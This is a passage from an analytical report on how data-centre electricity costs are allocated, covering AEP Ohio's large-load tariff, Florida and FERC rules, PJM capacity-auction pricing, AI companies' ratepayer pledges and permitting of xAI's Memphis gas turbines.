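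| Year | Capacity in the contract | Minimum charges that year | Collateral left at year's end | Minimum charges still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | – | – | $77 million | $153 million |
| 1 | 100 MW | $7 million | $69 million | $146 million |
| 2 | 130 MW | $9 million | $60 million | $137 million |
| 3 | 160 MW | $11 million | $49 million | $125 million |
| 4 | 180 MW | $13 million | $36 million | $113 million |
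| 5 | 200 MW | $14 million | $22 million | $98 million |
| 6 | 200 MW | $14 million | $8 million | $84 million |
| 7 | 200 MW | $14 million | None | $70 million |
| 12 | 200 MW | $14 million | None | None |

The collateral protects AEP Ohio well if a project fails early. From the end of the seventh year, the utility has no collateral, although the customer still owes it $70 million. By then, a tenant will have had to decide whether to replace its first AI chips. AEP Ohio may reassess the collateral if the customer's finances or ownership change, which would give it some warning if it watches closely.

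A customer can end its contract five years after the ramp ends by paying 36 months of minimum charges, or about $42 million. With a four-year ramp, that is the end of year nine, when exactly three years of the contract remain, so the fee saves the customer nothing. A customer that leaves sooner owes the minimum charges for the rest of the term.

An exit fee would benefit other customers. Power Magazine reports that under the settlement, AEP Ohio records the fee as a debt to its customers, adds interest and asks the regulator to approve a way of returning the money.

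A customer that needs less power can also ask AEP Ohio to reassign up to a quarter of its capacity to another data centre. The new customer must sign its own contract and post its own collateral, and neither party may pay the other for the capacity. This prevents a developer from reserving grid capacity to sell it.

The tariff is less clear about what happens if AEP Ohio supplies power late. According to Vorys, the contract period begins on the date AEP Ohio estimates in good faith that it can supply the site, but AEP Ohio's website suggests that it begins when the lines are ready. If the lines are late, the customer may ask the regulator to adjust the length of the contract, but the tariff provides no compensation.

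### Is the tariff too strict?

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the Ohio settlement and proposed an alternative. According to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026), the alternative would have moved more of the cost to households. The Counsel, a consumer advocate, had signed the settlement and so had reason to describe the alternative unfavourably.

In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), the Buckeye Institute, a think tank, objects to the tariff's 85 per cent minimum, 12-year term and exit fees. It expects demand from Ohio's data centres to grow from about 600 megawatts to as much as 3,700 by 2030, and thinks the tariff could drive that investment to other states. The Data Center Coalition makes the related complaint that such protections overlap.

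In Ohio the overlap is small. The exit fee replaces minimum charges that the customer would otherwise owe, and the collateral only secures them. A customer with a high enough credit rating, and cash of more than ten times the collateral, posts no collateral. Another customer could obtain a letter of credit, which would cost about $0.8 million in the first year if the bank charged 1 per cent a year. Such a campus costs billions.

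The minimum charge costs even a sound customer money if it reserves too much capacity. A site that contracted for 200 megawatts but peaked at 100, as the Texas average suggests, would pay for 70 megawatts it never used, or $5.7 million a year. That seems fair if AEP Ohio held the capacity for the site and turned other customers away.

The coalition's objection is stronger where the utility demands much more security. Tri-State, which supplies power to rural cooperatives in four western states, proposed a deposit of $2.7 million per megawatt (Jaffe, 2025, *Utilities adopt large load tariffs to cope with the costs*). For 200 megawatts that is $540 million, seven times the amount in Ohio. Tri-State has more at risk because it has to provide the electricity as well as the wires, but a deposit that size would matter even to a large developer. Tri-State also compared 11 tariffs across the country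 and found that, on average, they required security equal to seven years of minimum bills and an exit fee equal to five.

Price differences between utilities probably affect where data centres are built more than Ohio's collateral requirement does. In E3's *Comparing Large Load Tariffs for Data Centers Across U.S. Utilities* (2026), identical data centres would pay between about 6.4 and 9.4 cents per kilowatt-hour under five rate plans. For a 200-megawatt site with a load factor of 80 per cent, the difference between the lowest and highest prices is $42 million a year.

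Requests to connect in AEP Ohio's territory fell by half, according to the analytics firm Enverus, quoted by Jaffe. Many of the lost requests were probably duplicates, because developers often ask several utilities to connect the same project and build wherever they can get power first. A study fee and a requirement to control the land make it more expensive to apply to several utilities. Some serious projects may also have gone elsewhere.

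### What the minimum bill leaves out

The $1.17 million a month pays for wires. Ohio's data centres buy their electricity separately, either from a competing supplier or through the standard service that AEP Ohio arranges. The standard price for high-voltage customers has been about 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour since June 2026, so a 200-megawatt site with a load factor of 80 per cent would pay about $10 million a month at that price. The minimum bill guarantees AEP Ohio roughly a tenth of that amount, but does not protect whoever built power plants to supply the site.

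Since August, the regulator has at least tried to keep data centres from disrupting the standard service, where a few very large customers could otherwise have raised the price for households. A data centre that wants to join must give 180 days' notice and pay for AEP Ohio to buy its power separately. If it joins without notice, for example because its supplier has failed, AEP Ohio buys its power on the daily market, charges it the full cost and requires financial security.

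According to Jaffe, AEP's utilities in Indiana, West Virginia and Kentucky acquired 750 megawatts of generating capacity for data centres that did not materialise, and by December 2025 they were trying to sell it into PJM's regional market. Jaffe does not give the price, so the size of any loss is unknown. If the utilities resold the capacity for $100 per megawatt-day less than they paid, they would lose about $27 million a year. If capacity had become scarcer in the meantime, they could have made a profit.

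Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that such mistakes are hard to absorb because data centres are so large and concentrated that forecasting errors don't average out, as they tend to with thousands of small customers. A tariff like AEP Ohio's would not have covered the 750 megawatts, because it does not charge for generation. It might have helped indirectly if the utilities had waited for signed contracts and collateral before they bought.

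Florida Power & Light's tariff includes generation. Compute Law Blog's *Florida SB 484 large load tariffs for AI data centers* lists a charge of $28.07 per kilowatt a month to pay for new power plants, a 20-year contract and a minimum payment of 70 per cent. If the minimum applies to the generation charge, a 200-megawatt site would owe at least $3.9 million a month for generation alone, more than three times the whole minimum bill in Ohio. The customer must also provide security for five or ten years of those charges, depending on its credit rating.

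As at Hyperion, contracts under both tariffs end well before the utility has recovered the cost of its equipment. If AEP Ohio recovered the cost of a line evenly over 40 years, 70 per cent would remain when a 12-year contract ended.

Ohio's tariff also leaves data centres that signed contracts before it took effect on easier terms. They pay for at least 60 per cent of their capacity and can stay in a pilot scheme that bases much of their transmission charge on their use during a single peak hour of the year, so they can save a lot by cutting back in that hour. New data centres cannot join the scheme.

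Manufacturers doubt that the tariff will help them much. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Ohio Customers Face Another $3 Billion Transmission Hit in 2026* (2026) attributes 15 years of rising transmission prices largely to projects that receive little regulatory scrutiny. A minimum bill for new data centres does nothing about those projects, the lines whose cost PJM spreads among several utilities, or the price of power across the region.

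### Who is the customer?

To sign a contract under AEP Ohio's tariff, a company must name a specific site and either own the land or have the exclusive right to use it. An owner or a company that leases the whole site can therefore sign, but an AI company that only rents computing from a cloud provider cannot.

Suppose a developer sets up a company to build a 200-megawatt data centre in Ohio. A cloud company leases the building for ten years, and an AI company rents all the machines in it. The developer's company has no credit rating and little cash, so if it signs the electricity contract, it must post the $77 million. It can use cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee, but the tariff accepts a guarantee only from the signing company's ultimate parent or another company in the same group. That excludes the cloud company and the AI company, whose money is supposed to pay for the building.

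AEP Ohio's website gives a looser rule, under which a "financial sponsor" counts as part of the customer if it also signs the contract. A tenant might qualify, but this rule is not in the tariff book, and the book's general terms forbid AEP Ohio's staff to promise anything it does not contain. A tenant could still help by paying for the letter of credit. The bank would then owe AEP Ohio the money if the developer defaulted, but the tenant would owe AEP Ohio nothing.

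If the cloud company signs through a subsidiary, as Oracle did in Michigan, the parent company can provide the guarantee. The parent needs enough cash and ratings of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's. An investment-grade rating may not be enough, since S&P's lowest investment-grade rating, BBB-, is three notches below A-.

The AI company could sign the electricity contract itself if it leased the whole site, as Anthropic does from TeraWulf in Kentucky. Under Ohio's rules, Anthropic's BB+ credit rating is four notches too low to exempt it from posting collateral, so it would have to post the $77 million despite its large cash reserves.

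| Who signs | Who can guarantee the bill | What the AI company owes AEP Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's project company | Its parent or a sister company, if highly rated; otherwise a bank, or cash | Nothing |
| A cloud company's subsidiary | The cloud company, if highly rated | Nothing |
| The AI company | Its own parent or sister company, if highly rated; otherwise a bank, or cash | The whole minimum bill |

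AEP Ohio's risk is greatest when the developer signs, because the tenants can leave before the electricity contract ends. In the example, the cloud company's lease ends after 10 years and the electricity contract after 12. If the cloud company does not renew, the developer's company owes AEP Ohio $28 million for the last two years, when it has no rent coming in and AEP Ohio holds no collateral. The developer's company might find another tenant, particularly since the site already has power. If it does not, AEP Ohio has a claim on the company and its building, but the lenders probably have a prior claim on the building. The utility would be better off if the cloud company had guaranteed the bill for all 12 years.

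The AI company's absence from the electricity contract matters little if Oracle or Amazon has guaranteed the bill, but it is more serious if the only signatory is a project company that depends on that AI company for its income.

Ohio's tariff is meant to stop companies from lowering their minimum charges by splitting up. When AEP Ohio calculates those charges, it adds together the new sites of companies with the same owner. Two sister companies with 50 megawatts each would have a combined minimum of 72.5 megawatts if the utility treated them separately, and 82.5 megawatts if it treated them as one customer.

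AEP Ohio adds up sites by owner, not by tenant, so two unrelated developers that each built 50 megawatts for the same AI company would count as separate customers. The lost revenue would be small, about $67,000 a month. The larger problem is that both developers could default at once if their shared tenant failed, and nothing in the tariff would alert AEP Ohio to that risk.

### Several tenants on one site

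A developer can also rent one campus to several companies, each too small to reach the threshold. Ohio's tariff covers this case if the separate loads on a site add up to more than 25 megawatts. Florida enacted a similar rule in 2026.

Florida's *Large load tariffs for public electric utilities* (2026, section 366.043) defines a large-load customer as one that expects to reach a monthly peak of 50 megawatts or more at a single location. The definition includes everyone who has a "colocation or similar agreement" there. Colocation means renting space in a shared data centre for one's own machines. If three tenants use 20 megawatts each in one building, the law applies to all of them. A customer may not split its load into smaller connections to avoid the rule.

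Florida does not add up a company's demand across different sites, so a firm with three separate 45-megawatt sites would escape the law at each one despite using 135 megawatts in total. AEP Ohio would count the three sites together, but its method would miss unrelated companies that share a campus, which Florida's would catch.

Florida's definition of a large-load customer could cover some AI companies directly. An AI company that puts its own chips in someone else's building has a colocation agreement, so it is arguably a large-load customer even if the landlord holds the utility account. The law requires tariffs to make each such customer pay the full cost of serving it, including new power plants and lines, and to keep other ratepayers from bearing the risk of non-payment. On that reading, a utility could ask the AI company for a guarantee. A company that rents computing through the cloud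 probably has no "similar agreement", however much of the building's electricity its work uses.

A narrower reading is also possible, in which counting tenants together only determines whether the site is large enough for the tariff, and the landlord still signs and pays. The statute allows guarantees, minimum payments and exit fees but does not specify who must provide them. Florida's investor-owned utilities had to file compliant tariffs by 1 October 2026, and the wording of those tariffs will matter more than the definition.

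The same statute looks beyond the legal owner when it forbids utilities to serve large customers controlled by certain foreign governments. It defines control as the power to direct a company's management or policies "through ownership of securities, by contract, or otherwise". A legislature could use similar wording to make an AI company responsible for the electricity bill of a campus over which it has a decisive say.

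The law does not cover every utility in the state. FSU College of Law's *PSC Jurisdiction and Municipal Utilities* notes that Florida treats city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives separately and that the state regulator does not have full power over their rates. A developer who disliked the new terms could look for a site served by one of these utilities, though a small city utility may not have 50 megawatts to spare.

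### What the federal regulator has asked for

State tariffs set what a data centre pays its local utility. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates the interstate transmission system, which needs many of the larger upgrades. On 18 June 2026 it ordered six regional grid operators, including PJM and MISO, to justify their rules for large users or change them. FERC wants them to address how large users apply for service, how to keep other customers from paying for large users' upgrades, and what terms apply to data centres that share a site with a power plant or can reduce their electricity use on request.

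FERC's order on costs could affect who has to sign cost-recovery agreements. FERC asked for a standard agreement, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). Until now, utilities have negotiated these agreements individually. The Pennsylvania utility PECO has one with Amazon Data Services for a planned data centre, and ComEd in Illinois has signed five with data-centre developers. The agreements usually require security, a minimum contribution to the utility's revenue and an exit payment, which PECO can claim directly from an Amazon company and ComEd can claim from the developers. FERC commissioner Judy Chang has warned that negotiating case by case may not protect other customers.

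FERC proposes to define a large load as a commercial or industrial customer with a peak of at least 50 megawatts at a single site, connected at 69 kilovolts or more. That definition would treat Amazon and a developer's project company alike if their sites were the same size. The amount the utility could recover after a default would still depend on the guarantee in the standard agreement and on whether a tenant could provide it.

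The grid operators had until 17 August to defend their rules or propose new ones. They could also ask for a pause of up to 90 days to prepare reforms, which would move the filings into the autumn. FERC said it did not want to impose one solution on all six regions, so the agreements may continue to differ.

FERC also has limited power over the retail contract. It rejected Tri-State's first large-load tariff because the tariff included rules for the cooperatives' sales to their own customers, which are outside FERC's authority. A federal agreement could secure the cost of new transmission lines, but states would still decide who signs the contract for electricity and who can guarantee payment.

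## Who pays when data centres raise everyone's power price?

Other electricity customers currently pay most of the increase. A new data centre competes with them for the same power plants, and when plants are scarce the price rises for every buyer in the regional market. Connection contracts and large-load tariffs don't cover this cost, because the extra money goes to power plant owners and many of the people who pay it live in other states. Several AI companies promised in 2026 to shield households from this cost, but they left unclear how far the promises apply to rented computing and gave no method for calculating what each company owes.

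### One capacity auction, step by step

The best-documented case is PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM runs one market for electricity and another for capacity, in which it pays power plant owners to be available when demand peaks. Capacity auctions normally take place about three years before the year they cover.

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for that year, adds a reserve and arrives at the number of megawatts it needs.
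2. Owners offer their plants at a price per megawatt per day.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until it has enough. Every accepted plant receives the price of the dearest one.
4. PJM charges the cost to the companies that supply electricity to customers, roughly in proportion to those customers' peak demand. The suppliers pass it on in bills.

Suppose a region needs 10,000 megawatts, and owners offer 9,000 megawatts at $50, another 1,500 at $100 and a last 500 at $300. The grid operator needs all of the $50 offers and 1,000 megawatts of the $100 ones, so the price is $100:

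10,000 MW × $100 × 365 days = $365 million a year

An 800-megawatt data centre now joins the grid. The operator needs 10,800 megawatts, which uses up the $100 offers and 300 megawatts of the $300 offers. The price for everyone becomes $300.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-day | $100 | $300 |
| The data centre pays | – | $88 million |
| All other customers pay | $365 million | $1,095 million |

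The other customers pay $730 million more for the same 10,000 megawatts. The data centre pays its full bill at the same price as everyone else. Nearly all the extra money goes to plants whose owners would have accepted a price of $50 or $100.

High prices are supposed to attract new plants. If somebody built another 300 megawatts and offered it at $100, the price would fall back to $100. But a gas turbine ordered now takes five to seven years to arrive, according to *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026), and customers pay the higher price in the meantime.

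A smaller data centre, of 400 megawatts, would not have raised the price, because the region had 500 megawatts to spare at $100.

### What data centres have added to PJM's prices

PJM held its latest capacity auction in July 2026, for the year that starts in June 2028. According to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026), the price hit a temporary cap of $325 per megawatt-day, and PJM bought 138,318 megawatts, about 99 per cent of what owners offered, for $16.4 billion. It was still 6,831 megawatts short of its own reliability requirement. Only 525 megawatts came from new plants or upgrades to old ones.

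PJM also simulated the auction without the cap, using the plants then on offer. The price would have been $554.72 in most of the region, and the total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher for only 77 more megawatts. PJM cautions that owners might have bid differently without the cap, and that a cap can discourage investment.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that watches PJM's markets for abuses, estimates how much data centres add to the cost of PJM's capacity auctions. It compares each actual auction with one in which the demand forecast leaves out existing and expected data centres. For the July auction the difference was $6.3 billion, or 38 per cent of the total, the firm's president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive (*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). Without data centres the auction would have cost $10.1 billion, so they raised the bill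 by about 62 per cent. Over the last four auctions the difference totals $29.4 billion.

These figures overstate what households and ordinary businesses lose, because data centres also buy capacity and pay part of the increase. In the example above, the total rises by $818 million and the data centre pays $88 million of it. Some suppliers also own plants or have long-term contracts, which protect them from the auction price. Phillips, who writes a Maryland newsletter, adds in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that the $6.3 billion was preliminary and that Bowring is promoting a remedy, a separate auction for data centres, but neither point makes the comparison wrong.

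Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) puts the total cost of wholesale power at $116.53 per megawatt-hour in the first seven months of 2026, compared with $106.05 without data centres' effect on the capacity auctions. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year would pay about $105 more a year, or nearly $9 a month, if its supplier passed on the whole difference.

The $10.48 that the monitor attributes to data centres is 28 per cent of the increase in the wholesale power price, which rose by $37 from $79.57 a year earlier. About $24 of the increase came from the price of electricity itself, as opposed to capacity. In the first half of the year, fuel accounted for 35 per cent of the rise in PJM's real-time electricity price. Another 45 per cent came from penalty prices that apply when a transmission line exceeds its limit, many of them during a January storm. The monitor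 thinks PJM triggered most of these penalties wrongly, by lowering the limits in its software.

Data centres may also have contributed to those costs. On 26 May, for instance, lines in northern Virginia's "Data Center Alley" exceeded their limits for several hours. The monitor's $10.48 excludes any effect on electricity or transmission prices, according to Utility Dive. The full effect of data centres is therefore probably larger, but no one has quantified it.

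Much of the cost that data centres add to power bills is for data centres that may never be built. The market monitor for PJM attributed $6.5 billion of the costs in the December 2025 auction to data centres, about $6.2 billion of it for ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported. AEP Ohio cut its forecast of data centre demand by more than half once applicants had to sign contracts. If PJM's forecast is similarly inflated, its customers are committed to paying prices raised by a shortage that won't fully arrive, with no refund through the auction.

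Customers also pay for data centres in other states. Maryland's customers paid the same $325 as Virginia's, although "hardly any of these data centers are located in Maryland," as the state's consumer advocate, David Lapp, said after the December auction. His office has separately complained to the federal regulator that PJM's rules charge Marylanders $2 billion for transmission projects that data centres made necessary.

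### Why past bills and future prices point in different directions

A study by EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, and the software company Watershed found that data centres were associated with slightly lower household rates between 2015 and 2024. This is consistent with the monitor's findings, because a large new customer helps to pay for the existing system, as E3's arithmetic showed, and PJM had plenty of capacity for most of that decade. The next table uses PJM's own results, and the reserve is the capacity above forecast peak demand.

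| Year covered | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve PJM wanted | Reserve it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | $164.77 | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 20.0% | 14.7% |

The price rose ninefold when the surplus shrank from 2.7 percentage points to 0.7. Similarly, in the example, the first 500 megawatts of new demand cost other customers nothing, but the next megawatt triples the price. A study that ends in 2024 misses the increase, because the $269.92 price took effect in June 2025. Data centres caused only part of that increase, as the monitor agrees. In the same auction, PJM also changed how it rates the reliability of power plants, which reduced the capacity it could count.

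Grist reported in the spring that data centres were not yet the cause of rising bills in most places. A national average can therefore show little effect even while customers in PJM pay a good deal more.

Projections assume the opposite, that demand will grow faster than supply. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimates that wholesale prices could rise by as much as 50 per cent if data centres' electricity demand doubles in five years, according to Grist. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage because they also cover the cost of local wires. If wholesale power made up half of a bill, a 50 per cent rise in its price would add 25 per cent to the bill.

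The Texas model by Crosier and colleagues, all of them current or former Princeton researchers, is useful because one can check how it works. It starts with a price of $30 per megawatt-hour, at which ordinary customers use 55 gigawatts and data centres 8. Both groups use less as the price P goes up, but data centres react less:

ordinary use = demand at $30 × (70 − P) ÷ 40

data-centre use = demand at $30 × ((150 − P) ÷ 120)²

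Demand at $30 then grows by 3 per cent a year for ordinary customers and by 6 gigawatts a year for data centres. If nobody builds a power plant, supply stays at 63 gigawatts, and the price has to rise until the two groups' combined demand falls to that level. After ten years that price is about $58, which the paper rounds to $60, double the original $30.

The paper's formula gives a price of about $40 after ten years even without data centres, so data centres account for roughly two-thirds of the increase. The result depends most on the assumption that no new supply is added, which Crosier and colleagues present as an extreme case, not a forecast. If Texas added 6 gigawatts a year, the same equations would give about $35 after six years instead of $50, and at 9 gigawatts a year the price would fall below $30.

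In another respect the model is too mild. At $58, ordinary customers use only about 23 of the 74 gigawatts they would want at $30. Homes, shops and factories would have to use less than half as much as they do today while data centres took 40 gigawatts. Households can't cut back that far, so the price would go much higher or the grid operator would have to disconnect some customers.

Whether supply keeps up with demand depends on investors. Crosier and colleagues note that a company that already owns plants earns less from them when its new plant lowers the price, so it may stop building while demand is still growing. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) blames uncertainty about how many data centres will arrive and about PJM's next set of rules. An investor who thinks half the forecast demand is speculative has good reason to wait.

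### What the companies have promised

Trump's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026) announced on 4 March that seven technology companies had guaranteed that their data centres' energy needs "will not increase household electricity costs". Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* lists the seven as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic is not among them, but it had made its own commitment in February.

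The pledge is voluntary, and according to a legal briefing on Mondaq, it has no enforcement mechanism or penalties and gives customers no right to sue. According to the briefing, the pledge will probably matter indirectly, because Trump declared its commitments national policy. A consumer advocate can cite them when a utility proposes a cheap deal for a data centre, even if the developer never signed.

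Its clauses differ in how much they do about the market price.

- The signatories will "build, bring, or buy" the new generation they need. This is the clause that could prevent a price rise. In the example, 800 megawatts of new plant would have kept the price at $100.
- They will pay for new power lines and other delivery equipment, and will negotiate separate rates that they pay whether or not they use the power. These clauses resemble the large-load tariffs. They protect other customers from unpaid bills and do nothing about the auction.
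- They will work with grid operators on reliability and, where feasible, lend their backup generators in emergencies. Fewer shortages would mean fewer price spikes, but the pledge sets no amount.
- The guarantee about household costs covers everything, including the market price. It has no baseline, no measurer and no date.

Microsoft and OpenAI had each made a similar promise in January. Microsoft said it would ask utilities to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres. In a market like PJM, that is not enough to protect other customers, because charging Microsoft a higher rate does not change the auction price everyone else pays. OpenAI promised to pay its own way on energy at its Stargate campuses, which other companies mostly own. The promise covers buildings OpenAI rents, but not the computing it buys in ordinary cloud regions.

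Anthropic deals with the market price more directly than the others. It will try to bring new power online to match its data centres' needs and, where it can't, will work with utilities and outside experts to "estimate and cover" the effect of their demand on prices. This promise is firm only for data centres that partners develop for Anthropic. For capacity leased in existing data centres, it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect, and IBTimes UK found the position unchanged in late October.

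The pledge refers to the signatories and "their data centers" without defining whether rented ones count. A site's protection therefore depends on which of the parties has made a promise.

| Site | Owner or landlord | AI company | Who has promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saline, Michigan | Oracle, the main tenant and customer of record, signed the pledge | OpenAI signed too | Both |
| Amazon's Indiana campus | Amazon signed | Anthropic, if the campus counts as one that a partner developed for it | One or both |
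| Colossus 1, Memphis | xAI signed | Anthropic is undecided, because the site already existed | The owner |
| TeraWulf, Kentucky | TeraWulf did not sign | Anthropic, because TeraWulf is building for it | The tenant |
| An existing building of a neocloud that rents to Anthropic | Did not sign | Anthropic is undecided | Nobody |

The gap in the last row will probably grow as long as AI companies turn to neoclouds to get power quickly. Anthropic could close it by extending its commitment to all the computing power it rents, including in data centres that were already running when it started renting there.

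### How much does one company owe?

Anthropic has offered to cover its effect on prices, but the auction doesn't show how much a single company raised them. Suppose the 800 megawatts in the example are two campuses of 400 megawatts, each built for a different AI company. An expert working for either company could argue that the company owes nothing, because the price would have stayed at $100 if only its campus had been built.

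An expert working for the other customers would calculate the price without the first campus. It would have been $100 instead of $300, so that campus caused the whole $730 million loss. The same is true of the second campus, so together they would owe $1.46 billion, twice the actual loss. Each of these calculations is correct. Dividing the $730 million by megawatts gives $365 million each, which is probably the sensible answer, but somebody has to impose it on both companies.

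The monitor's division between existing and future data centres has the same weakness. It attributes almost all of the increase in the December 2025 auction to data centres not yet built, because it counts them last, after existing ones have used up the spare capacity. A tenant in an older building could cite that figure to argue that its share is close to zero. Dividing the increase by megawatts would give the tenant a larger share.

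The next difficulty is whom to pay. Anthropic says it will pay for grid upgrades through higher monthly electricity charges, which works if it or its landlord has an account with the utility that built the upgrade. But the price effect spreads across the whole market. If the local utility serves a tenth of the region's demand, a company that compensates that utility's customers covers $73 million of the $730 million loss. The rest falls on customers of other utilities, where the company has no account and no tariff allows it to pay them.

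Anthropic's commitment doesn't specify an amount, recipient or date for such a payment. The spending that companies have publicised goes to power plants and the grid. Google is paying for wind turbines, solar panels, batteries and grid upgrades in Minnesota under a deal with the utility Xcel Energy for 1,900 megawatts of clean power, and Meta will help to fund Entergy's next seven gas plants in Louisiana. Such projects may well hold prices down, but households can't tell from them whether the guarantee has been kept.

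Data centre companies could afford to pay. The $6.3 billion that the monitor attributes to all of PJM's data centres in the July auction is less than the $8.2 billion cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus. But no company wants to pay more than its rivals, and nobody has set the rule that would determine each company's share.

### One power plant, two claims

Building new supply avoids the problem of calculating refunds, since a price that never rises needs no compensation, but a cloud company and its tenant could both claim the same supply. Suppose Amazon has two campuses of 1,000 megawatts each, one for its own work and one that it rents to Anthropic, and it pays for one new 1,000-megawatt plant. Amazon treats the rented campus as Anthropic's responsibility and counts the plant towards its own campus. Anthropic counts the same plant because Amazon built it to serve the demand that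 Anthropic's contract created. Both could report that new power matches all their demand, even though the market has 2,000 megawatts of new demand and only 1,000 of new supply.

The opposite can also happen, with neither the landlord nor the tenant taking responsibility for a rented building's power. The landlord may treat it as the tenant's business, while the tenant treats it as part of the service it buys. A company that is the landlord of some buildings and a tenant in others, as Microsoft is, could make both arguments and end up responsible for the power in neither.

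Double counting does no harm at a site with its own plant. At Saline, Oracle's subsidiary is paying for storage that matches the campus's contracted demand, so it makes no difference to Michigan's customers if OpenAI also takes credit for it. Double counting does harm when companies report company-wide totals and one of them applies the credit to another site. A public list that tied each new plant to one campus, and each campus to one responsible company, would prevent this. The simplest choice of responsible company would be the customer of record, since the utility already knows who that is and how much power it uses. Its tenants could then claim a share of the plant only if it gave up the same share.

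A company can also raise the auction price even if its solar farm produces as much electricity in a year as its data centre uses, because PJM counts only the capacity it can rely on when the system is short of power. PJM has about 16.3 gigawatts of solar, but solar owners offered only 2.1 gigawatts of capacity in the July auction. The price can also rise when a data centre opens before its power plant. In the example, a four-year gap costs other customers $730 million a year, or $2.9 billion in all, even though the company has kept its promise to build.

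### Making the market charge the right customer

Bowring thinks the signatories can't keep their pledge in PJM under the present rules, because one auction sets one price for everybody. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants, and a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that don't.

In the example, the ordinary auction would then need 10,000 megawatts again and clear at $100. The data centre would buy its 800 megawatts from the remaining offers at $300 and still pay $88 million. The other customers would save $730 million. Plant owners would prefer to sell at $300, so this depends on a rule that keeps existing plants in the ordinary auction. PJM already has such a rule for most of them. Losing the windfall would also give plant owners less reason to build for ordinary customers.

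Separate contracts would also bring back the problem of who signs them. Anthropic will soon be able to leave SpaceX's data centres on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX would have to make the 15-year commitment and hope to recover the cost from later tenants.

PJM's next base capacity auction is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026, for the year from June 2029. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported that the market monitor and state consumer advocates wanted PJM to wait until it had taken data centres out of the demand forecast. Advocates from five states then asked the federal regulator to intervene by 8 December. The monitor warns that data centres could account for $5 billion to $10 billion of the auction's total cost, which can't go far above the recent $16.4 billion because the price cap still applies.

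PJM's board refused to postpone the December auction. According to Phillips, in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*, the board agreed that data centres are a root cause of the shortage but argued that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable. The board has a point if the data centres are built. If half of them aren't, customers will have paid for reserves at a price set by demand that never appeared. PJM can't know how many will be built, and under the present auction customers pay if it guesses wrong.

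PJM plans to buy the 6,831 megawatts it is short in a separate purchase, on 15-year terms. Its amended proposal would divide the cost according to the growth in large loads, so areas adding data centres should bear most of it. The federal regulator has suspended the plan until the end of February 2027. If the plan takes effect, PJM would still bill electricity suppliers rather than data centres, and each state's tariffs would determine how much of the cost reaches the customer of record.

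A tax would avoid the need to trace price increases to data centres. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider taxes on electricity use or on reserved capacity, which utilities already measure, and note that Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use. A state could spend the revenue on lowering bills. But a data centre in Virginia raises prices in Maryland, and Maryland can't tax it. A high tax in one state might also lead developers to build the next campus across the border, perhaps in the same power market.

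Faivre and Cen leave open whether the AI developer, the company that deploys the model or the data centre's owner should pay the tax. Owners are much easier to tax, because utilities meter each building's electricity but don't record whose model used it. The lease or cloud contract then determines who bears the cost. A tenant that pays the electricity bill and property taxes under a triple-net lease would probably pay this tax too, while a cloud provider that sold computing at a fixed price for several years would have to absorb it until the contract ended.

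## Can permits and lawsuits reach the tenant?

American air-pollution law applies to whoever owns or runs the equipment that pollutes. A company that rents computers usually does neither, so it doesn't need a permit or face lawsuits over violations. For example, xAI, now part of SpaceX, built the Colossus data centres around Memphis for its own models and later rented capacity to Anthropic and Google. The NAACP sued over the gas turbines that power one of the data centres, and the tenants are not defendants. They could still lose access to the computers if a court ordered the turbines shut down.

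### Turbines first, permits later

xAI opened Colossus 1 in 2024 in an old Electrolux factory in Memphis. The NAACP complained that it was running as many as 35 turbines there without permits. xAI removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The county health department approved those 15 in July 2025, and the NAACP and environmental groups appealed within two weeks, as Black Enterprise's *NAACP Challenges Elon Musk’s xAI Facility In Memphis Over Health Risks* reported.

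By then xAI was planning something much larger for Colossus 2. That data centre is also in Memphis, but its turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney writes in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough power on xAI's timetable. In July 2025 xAI's vice-president of operations, Brent Mayo, wrote to the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the plan. The department considered the turbines "mobile" and "temporary" because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and told xAI that it needed no air permits. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

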